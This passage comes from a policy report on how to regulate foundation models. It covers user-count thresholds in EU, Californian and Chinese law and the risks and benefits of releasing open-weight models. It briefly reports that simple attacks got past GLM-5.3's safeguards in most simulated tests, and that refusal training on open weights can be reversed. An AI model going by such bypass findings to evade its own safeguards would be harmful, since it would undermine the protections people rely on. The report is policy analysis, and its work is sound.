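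The study excludes AI's overall effect on jobs, since no single model causes it. It also excludes models in critical settings such as hospitals and financial systems, where the type of use matters more than the number of users. This leaves out much of the danger of products failing together.

Its definition of reach can also understate the harm from bias because it counts only direct users, who may be a small fraction of the people a model affects. If 500 recruiters use a model to screen ten million job applicants, the model has a reach of 500, even though a bias in it could harm millions. Other parts of the AI Act cover hiring, so this isn't necessarily a gap in the law.

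Another problem is that the study counts users of each model separately. A developer that spread 60 million users across four versions could report 15 million for each. This could take the developer below a threshold, depending on how different two versions must be for the law to treat them as separate models.

Even a perfect count would lead to duties only partly suited to the risks of wide use. Röttger and colleagues compared their proposal with the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The four risks that developers would always have to address under that draft all came from advanced capabilities. Red-teaming and protecting weights from theft do little about political bias, though a developer could include bias tests in the risk reports that the draft required. A regulator that used reach as a trigger would probably need to write some duties specifically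 for it.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

The AI Act already refers to reach but doesn't require the monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose. Röttger and colleagues do not settle whether the Act would allow a regulator to demand such reports.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk. According to the text in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, one criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The law presumes such an impact once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

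AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, makes the number of business users one basis for a decision by the Commission, so passing 10,000 doesn't by itself create any duties. The Commission must also consider the model's size, data, compute, abilities, and types of input and output. The Act's compute threshold, in contrast, takes effect without a Commission decision.

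The 10,000 threshold depends on how many businesses can use a model rather than how many do. Read literally, it could be met on the day a cloud company with 10,000 registered business customers in the EU added the model to its catalogue, yet an open-weight model that 50,000 businesses had downloaded without registering could stay below it.

It is also uncertain whether reach alone is enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a model should count as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which suggests that either is sufficient. But the same recital attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities", and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to such capabilities. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the Act allows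 the Commission to consider reach, but the provider of a popular model with unremarkable capabilities would still have a reasonable argument against a designation based on reach alone.

### User counts in other laws

Legislators have used user numbers more directly in rules for online services. Of the three examples below, the EU and Chinese thresholds were in force in December 2026, but California had repealed its own.

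| Law | Threshold | What it applied to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Online platforms and search engines | Risk assessments, audits and data access for researchers |
| California's SB 942 | More than one million monthly visitors or users | Publicly accessible generative AI systems | Hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio, and a free detection tool |
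| China's measures on human-like AI services | One million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | Services that offer sustained emotional interaction | Security assessment and a report to the provincial internet regulator |

#### The Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children and users' mental health. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue (Search Engine Journal).

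The designation rests on a count of people who use ChatGPT to search the web. OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million such users a month in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that this is only part of ChatGPT's audience, because many conversations involve no search. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). It is unclear how far the new duties extend to ordinary chat, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

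The Act regulates the service and not the model behind it. If another company builds its own app on an OpenAI model, the app's users don't count towards ChatGPT's total. But meeting the duties can still involve examining the model. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a proper risk assessment has to consider training data and how ChatGPT selects and cites sources. Approved outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Such access could help researchers detect the kind of bias that Röttger and colleagues worry about, which may only become visible across a very large number of answers.

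#### California drops its threshold

California's experience shows that a user threshold can be wrong for a duty that costs developers little to meet. SB 942, passed in 2024, applied to anyone who made a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users. The main duties began on 2 August 2026. On 30 September, the state enacted SB 1000, which removed the threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

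The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The bill's sponsor argued that the labels cost little compared with developing a model, which weakens the case for exempting small developers. The committee adds that the change would extend the duty to people who download and modify open-source systems. Few of these people would have a million users.

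The harm also doesn't depend on how popular any one system is. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes students who used "nudification" apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. An app with 900,000 monthly users would have fallen below the old threshold, but each victim would have suffered just as much. However, the makers of such apps may ignore a labelling law, and a hidden label doesn't stop anyone from sharing a picture.

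#### China's second check

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They cover products such as AI companions and virtual partners. The law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that they exclude general question-answering services, customer service bots and work assistants. The thresholds therefore don't apply to every popular Chinese chatbot.

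A provider of a covered service must carry out a security assessment when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also do one when it launches the service, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when there is a possible risk to national security or the public interest. The full list is in Article 22, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated into Japanese. This is a sensible way to use user numbers, which nobody knows before release. Every provider must assess its service at launch, and again if the service becomes popular. The later assessment can take account of how people actually use the product, such as whether many of them have become dependent on it.

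China's thresholds are low because its rules concern emotional dependence, which can be serious even in a service that is small for an online platform. The EU's threshold is 450 times China's figure for monthly active users. The two numbers serve such different purposes that neither helps much in choosing a threshold for foundation models in general.

### Stanford's case for demonstrated impact

All three of these laws count users of a product. Bommasani explained in 2023 that users of a foundation model are harder to count because most people use it only through another company's application. He still thought that a model's demonstrated impact on society was the best basis for heavier duties. He argued that governments regulate a technology because of what it does to people, so they should look most closely at the models that affect people most. EU product safety law is based on similar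 reasoning.

Stanford CRFM's compromise proposal for the AI Act listed seven quantities that could serve as proxies for impact. The table's middle column is based on the proposal's account of how to obtain each number. "High-risk" is the AI Act's term for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring.

| Measure | How to obtain it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who pay for the model | The developer already knows | Leaves out free users and downloads |
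| Dependent applications | Cooperation between developers and distributors, or market surveillance | Treats a joke generator and a fraud detector as equal |
| Dependent high-risk systems | Link the entries in the EU's registers | Leaves out ordinary chatbots |
| Users of all dependent applications | Cooperation or market surveillance | Counts someone with five apps five times |
| Users of dependent high-risk systems | Link the entries in the EU's registers | Leaves out people whom a system judges but who never use it |
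| High-risk areas in which the model is used | Link the entries in the EU's registers | Gives a small trial as much weight as a national system |
| Queries | Cooperation or market surveillance | One automated program can send thousands |

Linking registers would show which high-risk systems depend on a model, but not how many people use those systems. For that, providers would also have to report how many users each system has.

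Stanford CRFM left open which measure to use and how much impact should put a model in the higher tier. It wanted the EU's AI Office to set the threshold and be able to change it quickly, because in 2023 companies published too little about the use of their models for anyone to choose a number. It also allowed for other criteria if nobody had found a satisfactory way to measure impact by the time the law took effect.

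#### Too late for training

The most serious objection, which Bommasani acknowledged, is that impact becomes visible only after release, too late to influence training. Legal duties can then take a long time to apply. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the EU's threshold, but the resulting duties begin at least 15 months after that period ended. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot several times in that interval.

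How much a delay in imposing a duty matters depends on the harm. A year's delay is acceptable for a duty to study political bias, because bias causes harm gradually and a developer can correct it in the next version. But a year is too long if one of the first million users might cause a catastrophe.

#### Downloads and internal use

A second objection is that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor what happens to the copies. Download counts are a poor substitute for user counts, because one company might download a model once and serve ten million people with it, while 10,000 hobbyists might download it and never open the file. Röttger and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting users where the model runs, since a company that offers an open model to the public can count its own visitors. They ignore people who run a model only for themselves, because such people are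 too few to affect a threshold in the millions. That is reasonable for bias but less so for weapons, since a person who wants help with a weapon has good reason to run a model privately.

Measures of reach also fail when a developer keeps a model for its own use. A well-funded laboratory that avoids California's upper tier because it has few customers would also escape a user threshold. If 300 employees used an unreleased model to automate the laboratory's research, the model would have a reach of only 300 users. Yet it might be doing the work of thousands of people, and anyone who stole it would have a very powerful system.

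### Making products declare their models

To address the lack of data, Stanford proposed that downstream companies declare which models they use. In Bommasani's version, anyone registering a high-risk AI system in the EU's public database would name the foundation models it depends on. Stanford CRFM compared this to citations in scientific papers. Researchers can't track everyone who reads their work, but later papers cite the work they draw on, and Google Scholar can count those citations. The method would work for both open and closed models because the product's maker, not the model's developer, would report the information.

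The AI Act as adopted in 2024 provides for the registration of high-risk systems, and Springlex's *Annex VIII* (2024) sets out the information that providers must submit and keep up to date. Providers of these systems could therefore declare the foundation models they use without a new database. This would leave out most companion apps, coding tools and general chatbots, which give many models their reach. Stanford CRFM also raised the possibility of having all downstream developers declare the models they use, which would fill the gap but require paperwork from many small firms.

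A register would be harder to keep complete when companies modify models. For example, one company might publish an open-weight model, a second might fine-tune it and sell access under a new name, and a third might use the result to screen job applications. The third company may honestly name the only model it knows about, and the register would then show no connection between the product and the original developer. To prevent this, the second company would also have to name the model it started from. If 90% of companies make correct declarations, only about 73% of chains that depend on three declarations will be complete.

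Stanford CRFM noted that some developers didn't keep rigorous track of their model versions, so a product's maker may not know exactly which version to declare. Many products also use several models and choose between them according to price or the difficulty of the request. If an app has ten million users and sends 80% of their requests to one model and 20% to another, the regulator could credit each model with all ten million users or divide the users between them. Crediting both models in full exaggerates the total, while dividing the users could understate the importance of a model that handles only the most sensitive requests.

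The comparison with citations is also too favourable. Scientists expect to cite their sources, and a knowledgeable reader may notice a missing reference. A company may prefer to hide its supplier from competitors, and its customers often can't tell which model its product uses. Regulators could check some declarations against the customer lists of companies that sell access to models, but those lists would not cover companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

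California has been reluctant to make developers investigate their customers. The industry group TechNet complained that SB 1000 could make AI companies liable for content they knew nothing about. As enacted, the law requires a developer to act if it knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, but the developer doesn't have to look for violations, according to Morrison Foerster. A declaration from the product's maker fits this approach better than requiring the developer to trace every use.

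Even an incomplete register would be useful for popular commercial products. If a developer discovered that its model gave dangerous advice about a common drug, the register would show which medical products might repeat it and whom to warn. If most of a country's hiring software relied on two or three models, a regulator could see this and examine those models first. But the register would contain little about deliberate misuse, because someone who runs a modified model to plan an attack has no product to register.

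## Open release: does it warrant heavier or lighter duties?

Some researchers and officials want stricter duties for open-weight models than for closed ones, because people can misuse open-weight models unobserved. Others want lighter duties, because open models let hospitals, universities and small companies use AI without depending on a few large developers.

### What publication changes

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model, monitor its use or block a user. It also can no longer repair a safeguard after someone finds a way around it, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Training the model beforehand to refuse harmful requests helps little, because people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

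Outsiders gain much of the control that the developer loses. A clinic can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A university can adapt it to a language with few speakers or study how it works inside. Both can also rely on the model staying the same, because the developer can't change or retire their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, states that open weights are especially useful to people with few resources but make misuse harder to prevent and trace.

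For the largest models, this control is partly theoretical. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in the three-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people will therefore use such a model through a host, which can see what they do. But a criminal group with enough money can still rent bare servers and run the model unobserved.

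Closed models can be unsafe too. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note that some developers let customers fine-tune closed models, and that this can weaken the models' safeguards.

### The case for heavier duties before release

The main argument for heavier duties is that a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. Suppose there is a 2% chance that testers have missed a serious flaw in a model, and that attackers who find it cause $1 million of harm a week for as long as they can use it. If a closed developer fixes the flaw within two weeks, the expected harm is $40,000. If the model is open and attackers keep using it for two years, the expected harm is about $2.1 million. Extra testing that finds half of such flaws before release would prevent about $20,000 of harm from the closed model and $1 million from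 the open one.

This reasoning applies mainly to deliberate misuse. If an open model gives bad medical advice, its developer can publish a corrected version. Most honest users will eventually switch to it, but an attacker will keep the old one.

Some developers already delay publishing weights to work on safety. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and gave selected security partners access to it in controlled environments.

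The resulting safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so they have a commercial interest in this comparison. But AISI also found that the safeguards on other recent open models barely interfered with its tests.

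A delay is probably more useful for giving defenders a head start. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and at first limited it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Software companies could have used those months to fix many of the flaws that GLM-5.3's users might otherwise exploit. An open developer could offer a similar head start by giving defenders access before publishing the weights.

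### The case for lighter duties

The economic argument for open models is that they give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. In its own tests, AISI found large price differences on tasks that both models in a pair solved reliably. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while in another pair Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Mozilla, which advocates openness, also describes needs that commercial developers have little reason to serve in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), such as speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power.

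Open release also benefits researchers, who need model weights for several kinds of safety research, including AISI's own, and who can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once the developer has retired that model. Open models may also reduce the risk that many products fail in the same way, since companies can adapt the models differently. That benefit shrinks if all the products start from the same open model and inherit its faults.

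Developers of open models have also tended to disclose more. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 transparency index on which they scored on average 20 percentage points higher than developers of closed models. But publishing weights doesn't require a developer to explain where its training data came from. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Lawmakers who want transparency should therefore require it directly.

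Both attackers and defenders can use open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach this year. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

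These benefits are good reasons not to ban open models or impose duties that their developers can't meet, but they are weaker reasons not to require testing before release. A clinic that wants a private model loses little if the model arrives a month later with a report on its dangers, and the clinic may not need the most capable model. The cost of testing matters more for small non-profit developers, but a compute or capability threshold can exempt most of them.

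### How equal rules can have unequal effects

A law that treats open and closed developers identically can still burden open developers much more. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a law that makes developers liable for content from their models and from modified versions of them. A closed developer can refuse to host a harmful modification, while an open developer usually doesn't know that it exists.

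Suppose two developers each have 1,000 modified versions of a model in use. Each version has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, so without precautions each developer expects to pay $10 million a year. The closed developer hosts all its versions. If its monitoring prevents nine cases in ten, its expected bill falls to $1 million, which it can recover from customers. The open developer can't prevent any cases and has nobody to charge, so it still expects to pay $10 million.

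A supporter of the law could reply that the higher bill is fair because the open model causes more harm. That is a serious argument, particularly when the person who modified the model is anonymous or can't afford to compensate the victims. But an open developer also creates benefits that nobody pays it for. If it has to pay for all the harm that strangers cause with its models and receives little of the benefit, it may stop publishing even models that do more good than harm.

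A fairer rule would hold the developer responsible for what it could control. It could be liable for the consequences if it ignored an obvious danger in its own tests or published false information about those tests. A person who deliberately retrained the model to cause harm would be liable for that harm. In practice, responsibility isn't always so easy to divide. Kapoor and colleagues observe that open developers and their users have no settled norms about who is responsible for safety, and recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others.

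Watermarking raises the same problem. If a law requires a developer to ensure that every output carries a hidden label, whatever users do to the model, an open developer can't comply. It can only build the label into the version it publishes.

### Marginal risk

Developers of open models could reasonably object to a special duty if their models gave wrongdoers nothing new. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and existing technology, such as web search. They call this the marginal risk and assess it in six steps. The table summarises how they applied this method to two kinds of misuse in February 2024.

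| Step | Automatically finding software flaws | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; a single Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images |
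| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, pay for reports of flaws and protect systems in layers | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with an open model | Adapted open models make images of specific people with little skill, and have done so in several real incidents |
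| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against it | Defenders can use the models too, with better access to their own systems | Nobody can stop the spread of models that run on a phone, though platforms can remove versions made for this purpose |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep investing and have better tools than attackers | People will go on misusing the models already released |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

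The method is useful because it makes people who disagree identify the step they disagree about. Two people could agree that a model explains how a dangerous virus spreads, for example, but disagree about whether this matters when the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. Those six didn't show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

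A high marginal risk doesn't always justify a heavier duty on developers. Bommasani and colleagues consider licences for compute-intensive models a poor response to fake sexual images, since image models need little compute. Stopping the distribution of adapted versions of these models would be more effective. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't assess dangers nobody has thought of.

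An open model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. If users can easily get a closed model to help with an attack, an open model of the same ability adds little risk. If the closed model's safeguards improve, the open model's marginal risk rises even though the open model hasn't changed. Fasano and colleagues' comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude, if correct, suggests this has started to happen.

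### Small steps and a large rise

Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, even though the ten releases together have made the attack 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

How much an open release adds to attackers' capabilities depends heavily on which model it is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%, so by this measure K3.1 Pro adds nothing to what attackers can already download. But Moonshot's previous open model, Kimi K3, released in the summer, solved only 33.3%. Compared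 with K3, the tools available to attackers have improved greatly in a few months.

The latest open model is the right baseline for deciding whether to hold back a single release, because keeping K3.1 Pro private would achieve little while V4.1-Flash remained available. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of the year, is better for deciding whether open developers as a group need a new duty and whether hospitals and software companies need to improve their defences.

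A legal duty based only on marginal risk would also reward developers for waiting. The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability would bear the whole duty, while a competitor that published an equally capable model a week later would have almost none. Giving the same duty to the developer of every open model above a set level of ability avoids this, but some of the required tests would find nothing new.

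### How far behind open models are

The time between the release of a closed model and an open model of similar ability shows how long defenders have to prepare. Several groups have measured this gap, with quite different results. Epoch AI uses its general capability index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses another broad index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

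The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own overall measure, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's tests and an Epoch AI index cover hacking alone. Barry used the Epoch AI index in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Abilities and models compared | Lag |
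|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average in October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
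| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lag on secret questions may mean that some open developers have tuned their models to well-known tests, or that public questions were in the training data. Either would make the shortest estimates of the lag too low. All the figures also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have had equally capable private models earlier, and defenders with access to those have more time than the table shows.

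The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A regulator interested in preparation time should use the first figure.

Even eight months is short for legislation. The Spanish presidency circulated its draft of the EU's two-tier rules in November 2023, and providers' duties began 20 months later. A legislature that starts work on a law for open models only after a closed model shows a dangerous ability will almost certainly finish too late.

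#### Government tests of Chinese models

British and American government tests of the leading Chinese models provide the best evidence on whether open models are dangerous in absolute terms, which the lag does not measure.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability. CAISI still considered it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

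CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, which requires a model to complete a long series of steps by itself. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network.

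In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag between open and closed models has broadly held while openly available models have become more capable. A constant lag is therefore not reassuring, because open models that stay five months behind closed ones improve just as quickly.

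The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no staff trying to stop the attack, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) provide more realistic evidence in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

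That result undermines the 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Defenders still have some advantages, since they can run the same model on their own code first. But an attacker can now cheaply turn a published fix into an attack before most users have installed the fix. None of these tests measures how often criminals use open models in this way.

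### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can remove material from the training data to try to prevent the model from learning a dangerous skill, instead of relying on refusals. The developers of Evo 2 did this with virus genomes.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether people can restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added at the end of training could resist. The filtering didn't reduce their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so a user with a good search tool could get around part of the protection.

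Moonshot has tried a version of this on a much larger model. It removed material related to cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro further, because it didn't want to extend what freely available models could do. According to Constantin, a version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, and the released version solved 81%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the reduction in its score was modest. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from Kimi K3's 33.3%, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of that rise. The released model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. These figures describe the model as Moonshot published it, and they don't measure how much of the difference would remain if someone trained it on the missing material.

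Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model needs specific facts to help with a dangerous virus, and a developer can remove many of the texts that contain them. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want in the models they sell. A model that understands a large program well enough to repair it will often also understand how to break it.

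Filtering training data could still be a useful duty for open developers, since it is one of the few safeguards that may keep working after a model is released. The law would have to require evidence that the filtering worked, including after further training. Otherwise, a developer could remove a few obvious documents and claim to have complied.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

In response to Executive Order 14110, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published a report on open foundation models in 2024. It found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting the publication of weights or to rule out future restrictions. It added that a ban would make it harder to collect the missing evidence.

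NTIA based its conclusion on a lack of research, not on a finding that open models were safe. Kapoor and colleagues had described the same gap in February of that year. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on each risk, set thresholds in advance, and consider acting when a model crossed one. It admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do this for many risks.

It also proposed tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during this period, because nobody can remove an ability from circulation once an open model has it.

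Later events have supported much of NTIA's reasoning. As NTIA expected, closed models have been good predictors of open ones. Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks appeared in GLM-5.3 within about four months. That gap is too short for a government to collect evidence, evaluate it and only then begin to design a response. A lack of evidence also justified waiting in 2024, but evidence on hacking now exists.

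NTIA warned that restrictions on open release would depend on agreement between countries to be effective. The need for agreement is a bigger obstacle now because the strongest open models are Chinese. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, while Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. An American ban on publishing weights would have kept Ergo private and left the stronger model available to everyone. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. A commentary in Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their computer systems.

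That is a persuasive argument against a ban by one country, but governments can't secure their systems in time unless they know what open models will soon be able to do. They can test an open model as soon as its weights are public, as CAISI and AISI have done, though by then attackers have it too. Earlier warning has to come from testing the closed models that are a few months ahead. NTIA therefore wanted independent or government assessments of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones. So the risks of open release are also a reason to place testing duties on developers who never publish their weights.

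## Exemptions and duties tied to the distribution channel

Some rules already depend on how a model reaches its users. The EU exempts developers who publish a model under an open-source licence from a few duties. The US government has reportedly left open-weight models out of its pre-release testing. China's main rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public.

### The EU's open-source exemption

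Under Article 53(2) of the AI Act, providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write the documentation that other providers owe to regulators and to companies that build on their models. Article 54(6) also exempts open-source providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The table follows the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
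|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

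The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and the European economy, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. The second reason explains why the copyright policy and the data summary are still required, since the weights don't reveal the training data. It is less convincing for the duties that the exemption lifts, because the technical documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, which the weights don't reveal either.

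The exemption depends on the licence as well as on whether people can download the weights. Anyone must be able to obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a business to negotiate separately once its product passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a clause, with a limit of 700 million monthly users. A developer may still require credit, require modified versions to carry the same terms, or verify who is downloading the model. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

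If two developers publish equally capable models, one under a permissive licence and the other under a non-commercial one, only the first developer is exempt, although a criminal could ignore the licence and misuse either model equally well. The exemption therefore rewards developers for giving other people legal freedom, but it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

Charging money can end the exemption, but the Commission's reading allows the ways most open developers make money. A developer can publish the weights free of charge and still sell a hosted version, optional support or premium tools. It loses the exemption if academics get the model free while businesses have to pay, if the model won't work without a paid service, or if people can reach the model only through the developer's own website and that site charges them or shows them advertisements. Personal data also counts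 as payment, unless the developer collects it purely for security.

The developer must also publish enough information for others to use the model, including its abilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into a product.

#### Where the exemption ends

An open-source model with systemic risk gets no exemption. This fits the reasons for the exemption, because publishing weights can replace some paperwork but doesn't test a model for dangerous abilities or reduce them. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for removing the systemic-risk classification, but the developer can argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the exemption should apply again, but the developer must meet the full set of duties until the Commission decides.

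Duties increase sharply over a small range of training compute. The developer of an open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP needs only a copyright policy and a data summary, but at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP the developer needs everything in the table's last column.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a provider recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall might remove only the official copy and those on large hosting sites. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that reached the EU market before August 2025, so the developer of an older open model may not have published a data summary yet.

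### The American testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order identifies "covered frontier models" by their hacking abilities. It told several agencies to create a classified test of those abilities, and it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide what result qualifies a model.

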